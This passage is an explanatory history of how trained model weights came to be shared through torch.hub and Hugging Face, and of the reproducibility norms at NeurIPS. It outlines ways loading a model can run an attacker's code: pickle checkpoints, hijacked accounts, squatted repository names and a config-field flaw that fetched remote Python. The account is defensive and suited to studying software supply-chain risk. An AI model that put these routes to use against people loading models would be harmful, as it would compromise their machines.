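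Today a user who tries to load an unfamiliar repository has to type "y" before PyTorch will download it. PyTorch then saves the names of the owner and the repository, but not the version the user agreed to. If someone later breaks into the owner's account and changes the code, the next reload will run the changed code without another prompt.

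## How did Hugging Face become the default place to publish models?

With torch.hub, researchers still had to find a server for their weights. Hugging Face, a machine learning software company, stored the weights itself and supplied a library that loaded them by name. The library began in November 2018 as a PyTorch version of a single Google model. Two years later, anyone with an account could publish a model on the company's hub, in a repository with a version history. By late November 2026, the hub had more than 3.2 million public model repositories.

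### From one converted model to a public hub

The Google model was BERT, a language model that other researchers could adapt to their own tasks with modest hardware. Google had published its weights for TensorFlow, so PyTorch users needed a conversion. On November 5, 2018, Google announced in BERT's readme that researchers at Hugging Face had made a PyTorch version that worked with Google's checkpoints and reproduced Google's results. Google said it was not involved in making or maintaining it.

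The *PyTorch Pretrained Bert* page on PyPI, Python's public package index, explains how to load a model. A user wrote `BertModel.from_pretrained('bert-base-uncased')`, and the package downloaded the weights from Amazon's S3 storage service and kept a copy in a cache folder. One example on the page trained BERT to recognize paraphrases in less than ten minutes on a single GPU.

The downloaded files were pickle files, which Hugging Face had made by converting Google's checkpoints and saving the results with PyTorch's usual `torch.save()`. Hugging Face published its conversion script, so users could download Google's checkpoints and repeat the conversion. It also published notebooks that ran both versions on the same text and compared their intermediate results, which differed by less than one part in a million. The close match was good evidence that the conversion was accurate, but it didn't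 show that the pickle files were harmless.

Hugging Face soon added other organizations' models, including OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2, and renamed the package PyTorch-Transformers, according to PyTorch's hub page. Hugging Face later shortened the name to transformers.

From version 2.2.2, users could add their own models. Hugging Face's *Model upload and sharing* listed the steps: create an account, log in from the command line and upload a folder. Anyone could then load the model as `"username/pretrained_model"`. The instructions did not mention any review before publication. A stranger's model loaded with the same function as Google's, and the main visible difference was the username before the slash.

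On November 10, 2020, the company replaced this storage system with a separate repository for each model in Git, the version-control system that most programmers already used for code. According to the release notes for version 3.5.0, Hugging Face's *huggingface/transformers* (2020), the company had outgrown plain S3 storage and wanted version histories and private models. Users could now see who had changed a model and when, and could compare versions of text files such as the configuration. The large weights files stayed on S3, and Git tracked them through an extension. Users could see that the weights had changed, but couldn't tell how from a line-by-line comparison.

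In the notes, Hugging Face also announced that its staff could update users' models to keep them working with the library, and that owners would be able to opt out. This was useful maintenance, but it meant that the person named in a repository's address was not the only one who could change its files.

Publishing a model is now about as easy as loading one. After training, a researcher can call `model.push_to_hub("my-finetuned-bert")`, which creates a public repository unless the researcher or their organization has chosen otherwise. Hugging Face's *Sharing* guide highly recommends sharing models on the Hub "to push open-source machine learning forward for everyone!"

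### What `from_pretrained` does

Suppose a user calls `AutoModel.from_pretrained("julien-c/EsperBERTo-small")` to load a small language model for Esperanto. Hugging Face's *Models*, the reference page for a 2026 version of the library, and the guide *Loading models* describe roughly these steps:

1. Check whether the name refers to a folder on the user's disk. If it does not, treat it as a repository on the hub.
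2. Find the requested revision, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit. If the user has not named one, use the branch `main`.
3. Download the configuration and choose the model class that matches it. For most models, this class is part of the transformers library.
4. Download the weights, choosing a safetensors file over a pickle file if the repository has both.
5. Build the model with random weights, then replace them with the downloaded ones.

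The cache connects the name to particular files. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that the cache stores each file under a hash of its contents and has a separate folder for each commit, with links to that commit's files. In the page's example, two commits of the Esperanto model have different readmes but link to the same 321-megabyte weights file, so the disk holds only one copy. The hashes come from the same server as the files, so they don't provide an independent check on that server.

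A small text file in the cache records which commit `main` referred to at the last download. In an example from Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the file contains `aaaaaa`, and the owner then publishes a new commit, `bbbbbb`. The next download from `main` changes the record to `bbbbbb` and gives the user the new files, even though the user's program hasn't changed and nobody has asked the user to approve the update. By contrast, torch.hub keeps using the old copy until the user requests a reload.

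Often the new commit just fixes a mistake, but an attacker who takes over the owner's account can also use a commit to reach everyone who follows `main`. A user can avoid this by "pinning" the model, which means giving a full commit identifier as the `revision`. That identifier always refers to the same files. Exact pinning is easier than with torch.hub because Hugging Face accepts any commit in the repository.

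But users have to know about the option. Only the last example in the loading guide includes a revision, and that example is for a model with custom code.

### Models that come with their own code

New model designs often have no matching class in the transformers library, so their developers put Python files in the repository. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. Its repository includes `configuration_deepseek.py`, which defines the model's settings. Python has to execute this file to read the settings, although its name suggests a list of options.

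For a model like this, the configuration points to a Python file in the repository instead of a class in the library. If the user has set `trust_remote_code` to `True`, the library downloads the file, copies it to a folder for such modules and imports it. Otherwise the user must give permission first. The setting covers all the Python that the loader needs, so a user can't easily approve just one file, such as the one with a model's unusual word-splitting code.

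CERT/CC, the coordination center that warned about Keras models in 2024, found that the library's usual loaders check for permission before they download or save any of the repository's Python. But a newer feature, which lets a repository supply its own method for generating text, copied the Python file to the user's disk before asking for permission. The file could not run without permission, but a user who refused still had the repository's code in the cache.

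A more serious flaw let attackers avoid the question. The library lets users choose a faster program for computing attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another, and it can download that program from a repository on the hub. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes how an attacker could put the name of a repository into an internal field of `config.json`. The library copied the field without filtering it, then downloaded and ran the attacker's Python. This could happen during an ordinary `from_pretrained` call, with no remote code flag, and the victim would have seen nothing unusual.

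GitLab published its advisory on May 26, 2026, and listed every version of transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. The attack resembles the one Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras's JSON files. Users who had left `trust_remote_code` off were relying on the rest of the library to treat the configuration as plain settings.

### How many models need custom code?

Siddiq and colleagues made the first large count of models with custom loading code. They chose five hubs from a published list of 15, keeping those that were public, allowed custom code, worked with standard loading functions and let researchers list every model they hosted. The five were Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub, the Chinese hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG, and OpenMMLab, a family of computer-vision projects.

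They counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code`, a file called `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`, or a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. OpenMMLab uses its own loading library, so they included all its repositories. The last two columns of the table show how many of the selected repositories had at least one warning from Bandit or from Semgrep, another tool that scans code for risky patterns.

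| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | 7.70% | 4.60% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | 31.92% | 4.54% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | 6.73% | 15.94% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | 75.00% | 12.50% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | 46.15% | 38.46% |

The five platforms together had 46,097 such repositories, under 2% of the total, so most models on the large hubs load without any Python from their authors.

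The count is approximate. A file called `__init__.py` suggests that a repository contains loading code but may belong to an unrelated script, and the count would miss an untagged repository with unusual filenames. The total probably also includes duplicates, since OpenCSG gained 3,863 repositories with custom code in August 2024, after it introduced a feature for copying models from other sites. The figures also count every repository equally, regardless of downloads, so they do not show how often users run custom code.

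The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to two major releases that month, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Their only evidence is the timing. It is weak for Qwen 3, which came out on April 29 and left users two days to add to the April total. Nearly two-thirds of the custom models on Hugging Face generate text.

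To see what the code did, the team collected 128,487 Python files and traced which functions could run during loading. This removed training scripts and other leftovers that would have inflated the results, leaving 67,009 files, about half. They then ran Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL on these files, and YARA, which searches for signatures of known malware.

Most of the tools' warnings are poor evidence of danger. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program when some condition is false. Another 10,097 were for hard-coded passwords. Bandit's password rule searches for certain variable names, including "token". In security a token is a kind of password, but in a language model it is a piece of text, so ordinary model code often triggers the rule. The same confusion may explain why 98% of CodeQL's findings were for unsafe comparisons of secrets. Siddiq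 and colleagues read those findings as a sign of weak security habits, and they cite an earlier result in which 91% of Bandit's warnings were correct, but that figure may not hold for language-model code.

How the platforms rank on safety also depends on the tool. Bandit flagged repositories on OpenCSG almost five times as often as on ModelScope, while Semgrep flagged repositories on ModelScope more than three times as often as on OpenCSG.

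Semgrep reported 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization on Hugging Face, mostly involving pickle, and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. Bandit flagged 3,803 downloads from Hugging Face as unsafe, which it does when code does not pin a version. A user can therefore pin a repository to one commit and still run code that fetches the latest version of another repository.

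YARA matched something in 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, but more than four-fifths of its matches were for a 3D design format. Others were for traces of virtual machines, which malware sometimes looks for but which also appear in harmless files. Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of malware in the loading code. Static analysis can't rule malware out, because it examines code without running it, and Python programs can assemble commands or choose modules while they run. It also usually can't show whether the author had a good reason to include a download or a system command.

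### What a single host solved and concentrated

By the early 2020s, Hugging Face already hosted far more models than other hubs. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reported over 60,000 models there, fifty times as many as in the next largest registry it examined, and presented a dataset of 63,182 of them. In January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues reported around 2.1 million. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026, about 55% more than the January figure and about 52 times the 2023 dataset. Many of these repositories are copies or adaptations of other models, so the number of distinct models is much smaller.

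Hugging Face was attractive partly because it was convenient. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used the site, most of them engineers. They considered models from hubs easier to adopt than models from GitHub projects. Several said they could find a model easily because the hub sorts models by field and task. Others liked being able to test a model through the hub before committing to it. All 12 had published models on Hugging Face, so they were not a random sample, but their reasons match the problems with the earlier channels.

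Central hosting largely solved the dead-link problem of the Caffe years. Hugging Face keeps a model's description, configuration and weights at one address, which still works after a student graduates or a laboratory redesigns its website. Earlier versions remain available by commit unless someone removes them. When the company changed its storage in 2020, it copied new files back to the old system so that existing programs would keep working. Links can still break if an owner deletes a repository.

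Other developers then built on the same system. The programs that share Hugging Face's cache layout include llama.cpp, a popular tool for running language models on personal computers, and libraries in Rust, Swift and Java. As more programs could load models by their Hugging Face names, authors had more reason to publish there, and the growing number of models gave programmers more reason to support the site.

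As a result, one company now controls much that used to be spread over hundreds of servers. It decides who owns a username, which commit `main` refers to and which files the server sends. It also develops the library that most of its users load those files with. A university server failure in 2014 affected users of one or two models, but a long outage at Hugging Face would stop programs worldwide that download models when they start. An intruder who controlled its servers could also reach far more people than the owner of any single repository could. But a company of this size can employ security staff and scan every upload, which a graduate student sharing models on a homepage could not do.

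### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the price as $12,930,300,000 and wrote that more than 18 million people and more than 200,000 companies used the site. According to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, Hugging Face's shareholders will receive about $11.9 billion in cash, and up to $1 billion in equity is meant to keep its employees.

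Huang promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem." He said it would keep hosting open models from every developer and supporting different cloud services and rival chips, and that users would not need Nvidia hardware. The filing repeats the commitment to support other companies' chips. It also includes a warning to investors that governments might restrict open models, which would hurt the platform.

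There are reasons to believe the promise. A hub that favored one chipmaker would drive away some of the people who make it valuable, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people run open models. But Nvidia would have a strong interest in which models and tools work best on the site. It already describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data there, with more than 500 models. Huang did not say in his announcement how long the commitments would last or who could enforce them.

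The sale still needs regulators' approval, so Hugging Face remains an independent company for now. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, and there had been no news of a closing by early December 2026.

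## Why did researchers come to expect published weights?

In 2014, researchers published trained weights as a favor to colleagues. By 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was encouraging authors to include a trained model with their code. Retraining was expensive, other researchers wanted the original model for fair comparisons, and a widely used model brought its authors attention. Conference rules then made the habit more formal, covering training details, statistics and eventually misuse, but not whether the files were safe to load.

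### The case for release in 2014

According to the Caffe paper by Jia and colleagues, researchers used to release a trained model only "sometimes", when they thought it worth the trouble, even though replication could take months.

They also argued that trained models alone "are not sufficient for rapid research progress". Someone with only the weights can run a model, but may not know how to train a variant or find out why the model works. Berkeley therefore published the training recipes and code with its reference models.

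The paper gave two reasons for doing this. Other people could reproduce Berkeley's models, and they could use them as a "warm start" for fine-tuning, which means training a model further for a new task. Fine-tuning does not require the original recipe, so a researcher who wanted to recognize bird species could take the weights, replace the last layer and continue training without checking how Berkeley had trained the rest.

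### Months of training on one GPU

The most obvious reason to share trained models was that training took so long. Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2016), in *ImageNet pre-trained models with batch normalization*, reported that a large model such as Oxford's 19-layer network still took several months to train on a high-end GPU. They also noted that most of the recent work they surveyed, from object detection to image captioning, started from networks already trained on ImageNet. If twenty laboratories had each spent three months training their own copy, they would have used five years of GPU time to produce nearly the same model.

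Publishing the code didn't reduce the computing power needed to train a model. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) listed this as one of the most frequent objections to a code policy at NeurIPS. Some researchers saw little point in asking for code if the experiment needed more machines than any reviewer had, and they gave BERT and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as examples. Pineau and colleagues replied that other groups had reproduced both within months, if not weeks. That is a good answer for groups with plenty of computers, but a student with one GPU still needed somebody else's weights.

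### Fair comparison with earlier work

To show that a new method beats an earlier one, researchers have to measure how well the earlier one performs. If they retrain it themselves, they may tune it less carefully than their own method. Pineau and colleagues cite several studies in which new methods were often no better than older ones once someone searched more thoroughly for good hyperparameters or tried different random starting weights.

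With the original weights, researchers can test the older model as its authors left it. Authors also have a selfish reason to publish their weights, because other researchers are then less likely to compare new methods against a badly trained version of theirs.

Having a model's weights is not always enough to reproduce its published results. Karpathy and others had the right weights for Oxford's 16-layer network but could not match its published error, because they did not follow the Oxford team's evaluation procedure.

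Authors can explain such details by email, if they answer. Pineau and colleagues cite a study in which Edward Raff counted 63.5% of 255 papers as replicated. The figure was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Authors who were confident in their results may have been more willing to help, so the help probably accounts for only part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that papers often left out something important, and published code and weights can supply some of it without an email.

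### The NeurIPS program of 2019

NeurIPS turned these informal pressures into a program with a code policy, a checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Joelle Pineau, lead author on the report about the program, worked at McGill University and at Facebook AI Research, part of the company that developed PyTorch.

The code policy applied to papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. If a paper was accepted, the organizers expected its code by the deadline for the final version, but did not require it. Authors could submit a cleaned-up reimplementation instead of the code they had run. They could also submit code that others couldn't run, for example because it depended on private data, as long as they explained what was missing.

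Authors had to fill in the checklist, though they could answer "no" or "not applicable". Version 1.2, from March 2019, included items on the mathematical setting, the data, the choice of hyperparameters, the number of runs and the computers used. It also had an item for a link to downloadable source code, but none for trained models.

Pineau and colleagues compared the share of papers with code at NeurIPS and at ICML, another large machine learning conference:

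| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The rise is large, and the organizers didn't compel anyone to share code. But the table can't show how much of the rise the policy caused, since there was no comparison group and code sharing was already becoming more common. The submission figure for NeurIPS 2019 also relies on authors' own answers. Reviewers confirmed the code for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it, though some reviewers may have missed a link.

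The organizers also surveyed reviewers. In 5,298 responses, the reviewer said code was available. The reviewer had looked at the code in 2,255 responses and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881, the reviewer had not received code but wanted it. Submissions with code also received higher scores, and this was very unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers could have been rewarding openness, or well-organized research groups could have both written better papers and had their code ready. Ambitious authors had reason to share their code in either case.

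These figures cover only code. Pineau and colleagues did not report how many papers came with weights, and they wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the program improved the papers' quality.

### Trained models join the checklist

The rules began to cover trained models the following spring. Version 2.0 of *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), dated April 7, added a group of items for shared code, including "(Pre-)trained model(s)". A day later, Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced a companion checklist from Papers with Code, a free site that matched papers with their code and had joined Facebook's AI group the previous December.

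Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020) lists five things that a good repository should contain:

1. a list of the other software it depends on
2. the code for training
3. the code for evaluation
4. pretrained models
5. a readme with a table of results and the exact commands that produce them

The Papers with Code guide gives practical reasons for its fourth item, pretrained models. Other people can check the final results without training the model again, which should increase their trust. They can also fine-tune the model on their own data or just try it out. Under its 2020 policy, NeurIPS encouraged authors to submit a pretrained model along with other components. In 2021 it adopted the guide as official guidance, which was recommended but not mandatory.

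The site also appealed to authors' self-interest. Its staff took a random quarter of the official code repositories for NeurIPS 2019 papers, checked each one by hand for the five items, and compared the results with the repositories' GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a repository or show approval. Repositories with all five items had the most stars, with a median of 196 and a mean of 2,664.

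The mean is misleading because only 18 repositories in the analysis had all five items, and one of them was PyTorch itself, with 36,549 stars. Another, a collection that Google uses for many research projects, had 7,657. Without those two, the mean drops to about 235.

Of the 221 repositories in the sample, 51 (23%) included a pretrained model. Those 51 had a median of 107 stars, and the others had a median of about 14. This doesn't prove that uploading weights makes an author popular. Large companies release more models and have more followers. A paper about the theory of clustering has fewer potential users than one about image generation, and it may have no model to release. But the comparison is fairly strong evidence of an incentive, because an author who looked around in 2020 would have seen that the best-known projects tended to come with weights.

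If the 23% found in the sample holds for the 74.4% of accepted papers with code, only about 17% of NeurIPS 2019 papers came with a trained model. Even allowing for theoretical papers, most researchers who released code had not yet released weights when the organizers began to ask for them.

### What the rules left out

The table below shows whether the checklists of 2019 and 2020 and the current instructions from NeurIPS and ICML include a request for a safe file format, a hash or a digital signature.

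| Document | What it requests about trained models | Safe format, hash or signature |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility checklist 1.2 (2019) | Nothing | Not requested |
| Reproducibility checklist 2.0 (2020) | Include them with shared code | Not requested |
| Papers with Code checklist (2020) | Include them, as one of five items | Not requested |
| NeurIPS paper checklist (2026) | Release a checkpoint, or offer another route to reproducibility | Not requested |
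| ICML author instructions (2026) | Nothing; code is encouraged | Not requested |

Papers with Code came closest to giving technical advice about files. Its guide compares nine places to host a model, including Google Drive, Dropbox and Hugging Face, by size limits, bandwidth and support for versions, but not by security. The guide's readme template for authors has a sample link to a file on Google Drive called `mymodel.pth`. PyTorch users usually give the ending `.pth` to pickle files, which can run code. An author who followed the template closely would have published such a file without a hash.

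The template is still in circulation. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook refers authors to the Papers with Code guide for "more detailed guidelines" on submitting code. It also gives authors a general duty to consider whether their research could create security vulnerabilities. That passage is about applications of the research and does not mention file formats, though a careful author might take it to cover a pickled checkpoint.

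NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its Evaluations and Datasets track to treat submitted code "just like any other untrusted code", because nobody has vetted it. It recommends running the code in a container, a virtual machine or a cloud computer cut off from the network. Reviewers who also load the weights there will have some protection from a malicious pickle file. But the warning covers source code and web links and does not mention weights, so a reviewer who thinks of a checkpoint as data could follow it fully and still open the checkpoint on an ordinary laptop.

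Peer review makes this more awkward in two ways. NeurIPS limits supplementary files to 100 megabytes, enough for about 25 million weights at 4 bytes each. Oxford's 16-layer network from 2014 has about 138 million, so researchers submitting even a fairly old design would have to host the weights elsewhere and send a link. Review is also anonymous, so authors must remove their names from any code or files they link to. The conference knows who they are, which should discourage attacks, but reviewers are supposed to load the model without knowing who made it.

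ICML (2026) encourages authors to submit code and considers its availability when deciding which papers to accept, but its author instructions do not mention weights. NeurIPS goes further but still does not require published weights. Its current checklist accepts a released checkpoint as one way to make a result reproducible, but authors can instead give detailed instructions for replicating the result or provide access to a hosted model.

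### Reproducing a result and rerunning a file

Papers with Code wrote that users who evaluate a released model can see that the results are credible. This is true in a limited sense. Suppose *A*(*w*) is the accuracy, on a fixed set of test images, of a model with weights *w*, and a paper reports an accuracy of *a*. A user who downloads the weights and runs the evaluation code checks that

*A*(*w*) = *a*.

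The paper usually makes a larger claim, that a certain training method produces models this good. To test that, someone has to train a new model on the data *D*, with a new random seed *r* (the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples). Writing *T* for the training method, they check that

*w*′ = *T*(*D*, *r*) and *A*(*w*′) ≈ *a*.

Published weights can reproduce a paper's reported accuracy even when training a new model with the method it describes would not. This can happen if the researchers accidentally included test images in the training data, or if they trained ten models and published the one that happened to score best. Rerunning the weights mainly catches mistakes in the results table or a missing detail of the evaluation.

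Pineau and colleagues call work "reproducible" if repeating the experiment with the same data and tools gives the same result, and "robust" if the result holds when someone rewrites the code but uses the same data. Checking either requires repeating the analysis, which includes the training when the claim is about a training method.

In 2016, Simon and colleagues at the University of Jena in Germany published a release that supported both kinds of check. They trained several ImageNet networks in Caffe and released the weights, all the files needed to repeat the training, and the log of each run. Someone retraining a network can compare its progress with the log after a day or two, instead of waiting months to find out that something went wrong. The team also said that it published the final model from the end of training, rather than the one that scored best on the validation images.

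The Jena team also tested another group's method. The inventors of residual networks, a very successful design from 2015, had released trained models but no code for training them in Caffe, so the team wrote its own and trained a 50-layer version. Its top answer was wrong for 24.6% of the validation images, compared with 24.7% for the original model. Downloading the inventors' weights could have confirmed the 24.7% figure, but only retraining could show that the published description was enough for another group to match it.

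Simon and colleagues added batch normalization, a step that rescales the values passing between layers, to AlexNet and the 19-layer Oxford network. Their lower error rates (39.9% instead of 42.6% for AlexNet) therefore reflected improved designs rather than reproductions of the old results.

Even with every file, a user could not expect to recreate the Jena weights exactly. Training the residual networks sometimes failed suddenly, and the team restarted it from the last saved copy with the images in a new random order. Someone who retrains such a network will normally get different weights, and so a file with a different hash, even if the model is just as accurate. A successful reproduction therefore supports the method but does not show that a particular published file came from it. Most releases had less complete records than Jena's.

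In 2026, AI agents greatly reduced the work of attempting the harder kind of check. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) is a guide for coding agents in a project to reproduce the main claims of every paper at that year's conference. It notes that many AI papers still come without code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges counted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. For 242 papers, separate teams reached conflicting results. Some tests were smaller than the original experiments, so the other 88% did not necessarily fail. Missing files were also a problem, which suggests that researchers still have reason to ask for weights and code.

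### Developers who held their weights back

The best-known exception to the new norm was GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, as NeurIPS was preparing its code policy, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

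Critics replied that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and that other researchers could not check its claims. Withholding the weights also delayed others for only a limited time. In August, two researchers from Brown University released their own version of the full-sized model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued that publishing a fake-news generator could help people defend against fake news. Their model, Grover, was good at writing false articles and at detecting the ones it had written.

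Both sides argued about the risk that the model's output would deceive readers. They said little about whether a checkpoint could be used to attack the researcher who loaded it.

The same was true of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for access, under a license that banned commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began to share the weights through BitTorrent, a system for passing files directly between users. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak because they were worried that people might use the model for fraud, harassment and malware.

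But the leak also put the people who downloaded it at risk. Meta had distributed the original weights as `.pth` files, so anyone who loaded the leaked copy with PyTorch's usual function was unpickling a file from an anonymous stranger. BitTorrent checks each piece of a download against a hash, but the uploader supplies those hashes, so a match didn't prove that the file was Meta's. The main leaked copy appears to have been genuine, but downloaders had little way of knowing that in advance unless they could compare it with hashes from someone who had received the files from Meta.

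The NeurIPS conference checklist now includes a question about safeguards for models with a "high risk for misuse", and suggests usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters. These safeguards limit what users can do with a model, but a checkpoint released with all of them could still be malicious.

Developers now follow both norms, sometimes within the same company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers use the models over the internet. Customers never load the checkpoints of these models, so they avoid the danger of a malicious file, but they also can't inspect the weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and Google and OpenAI publish some of theirs. Before OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking,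 to estimate what an attacker might do with the weights. It then published the models as safetensors files.

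## How did users decide which checkpoints to trust?

By the early 2020s, users could choose among tens of thousands of published models, but hardly anyone could check one by looking at it. The weights are millions of numbers, and few people read a pickle program before they load it. Most users relied on indirect signs, such as a well-known company's name or a high download count. These signs are fairly good evidence that a model is useful but much weaker evidence that its files are harmless. In 2026, attackers faked several of these signs on Hugging Face.

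### What each signal shows

| Signal | What it is evidence of | How an attacker can get it |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper | Reviewers thought the method worth publishing | Cite somebody else's paper |
| The author's institution | The owner of the page or account claims to work there | Register a similar name |
| A recommendation in documentation | The writer found the model useful at the time | Register a recommended name that nobody owns, or break into the owner's account |
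| Download count | People or programs have requested the files many times | Request the files automatically |
| Likes and a place on the trending list | Many accounts have shown interest recently | Create many accounts |
| A verified badge | The organization controls a certain web domain | Break into the organization's account |

A paper was most useful for judging a checkpoint when researchers found the weights through the paper itself or its authors' web page, as they usually did in 2014. On a hub, anyone can write a readme that cites a famous paper. In their 2023 study of Hugging Face, Jiang and colleagues found that documentation commonly left out performance figures or cited a paper for them, with no assurance that the paper's authors had tested the same model.

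An honest recommendation can still lead a reader to a malicious model. Checkmarx, a security company, found popular sample code from large technology firms that could run malicious code if a reader used it as written. The samples called `from_pretrained` with the path of a local folder, such as `my-folder/my-model`, which has the same format as the owner and model name used on the hub. If the reader doesn't have that folder, the library looks for the same name on the hub, where an attacker may have registered it.

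Download counts include repeated downloads of the same model by automated systems, and they do not show whether anyone examined the files. If every user relies on the count, a model can become very popular without anyone checking it.

### Eight hubs in 2022

In *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022) searched the web for model hubs and sorted the eight that met their criteria by who could publish a model.

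| Type | Hubs | Who could publish | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Hugging Face | Anyone, without review | 60,904 |
| Gated | TensorFlow Hub, Model Zoo, PyTorch Hub, ONNX Model Zoo, Modelhub | Outsiders, if the hub's staff approved the model | 2,549 |
| Commercial | Nvidia NGC, MATLAB Model Hub | The hub's own staff | 510 |

About 95% of the models were therefore on the one hub that reviewed neither the model nor the person who uploaded it. The gated hubs reviewed only the model. Jiang and colleagues compared choosing a hub to choosing between Apple's app store and Android's, and argued that gated and commercial hubs avoid many of an open hub's risks but receive fewer contributions. This is plausible, but they did not measure the benefit because they couldn't study those hubs' security features from outside.

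Hugging Face had four main defenses: permissions for members of an organization, verification of organizations, automatic malware scanning, and signed commits, which let a user check who made a change.

They also wrote that many open hubs lacked a proper check that the file a user downloads is the same one the author uploaded, so an employee or intruder with access to the servers could alter a checkpoint. They noted that the malware scanner, ClamAV, was a general antivirus program not designed for models. Someone had already uploaded a demonstration called `totally-harmless-model`, which ran code when a user loaded it, and the hub gave no warning.

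The same study tested whether users could rely on a model's stated accuracy. The team examined 239 models for three tasks and found checkable claims for 148. Many models did not perform as documented, and some, including models from Facebook, missed their stated accuracy by more than 5%. Such errors waste users' time and hide tampering, because a user who gets a worse result than documented has little reason to suspect an attack if untampered models often fall short too.

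A few accounts also had access to a disproportionate share of the repositories. An attacker who broke into one of these accounts could have changed hundreds of models, each with whatever reputation it had already earned.

### What twelve experienced users looked for

For a 2023 study, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users about how they chose models. The researchers ranked paying and regular users separately by the number of models each had published, and wrote to the top 50 on each list. Nine of the 12 who responded had paid accounts. The participants had published between 4 and 2,500 models each, and the interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

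Their accounts were similar enough for the researchers to combine them into one process with four stages:

1. **Reusability assessment.** The engineer defines the task and decides whether an existing model could do it. Three participants reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own.
2. **Model selection.** The engineer chooses an architecture and then a particular model that uses it, considering popularity, training data and ease of use.
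3. **Downstream evaluation.** The engineer downloads a few candidates, fine-tunes them, and compares the results.
4. **Deployment.** The engineer fits the chosen model to the hardware and software that will run it.

The engineer can return to an earlier step if a model performs poorly. This process is a sensible way to find a model that works, but it includes no step for deciding whether a file is safe to open. The engineer also has to load the candidates to compare them, so a malicious file could do damage even if the engineer later rejected the model for poor accuracy.

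Participants commonly chose models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, explaining that these companies clean their datasets carefully and that their models are easy to fine-tune. Almost all participants also considered popularity important. One said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good place to start, and another said that popular models are usually maintained and that popularity can indicate quality. Several cared less about maintenance because they planned to retrain the model anyway.

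Ten participants complained about missing information, and nine about differences between claimed and actual performance. Only three raised security or privacy, although trustworthiness was one of the interview's three main themes. The paper's examples concern private data sent to Hugging Face's servers, models trained with malicious intent, and hidden biases that users can't investigate without training logs, but none involves a file that runs code when a user loads it.

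The few people interviewed were among the hub's most prolific contributors and knew the site unusually well. Beginners may depend even more on download counts because they have less experience, but these interviews cannot show that. The interviews do suggest that expertise in machine learning did not by itself make people think of a checkpoint as a program.

### Defenses that few owners used

Participants said they valued knowing where a model came from. To see how well Hugging Face supported this, the team used STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding threats to a system. An analyst draws a diagram of how data moves, marks the boundaries where it passes from one party's control to another's, and looks for six kinds of threat at each boundary. The team considered four of these at the boundary between users and Hugging Face: impersonation, tampering, denying responsibility for a change, and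 gaining more access than intended.

| Defense | What it should prevent | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Verified organizations | Impersonation | 199 of 6,243 organizations (3.19%) |
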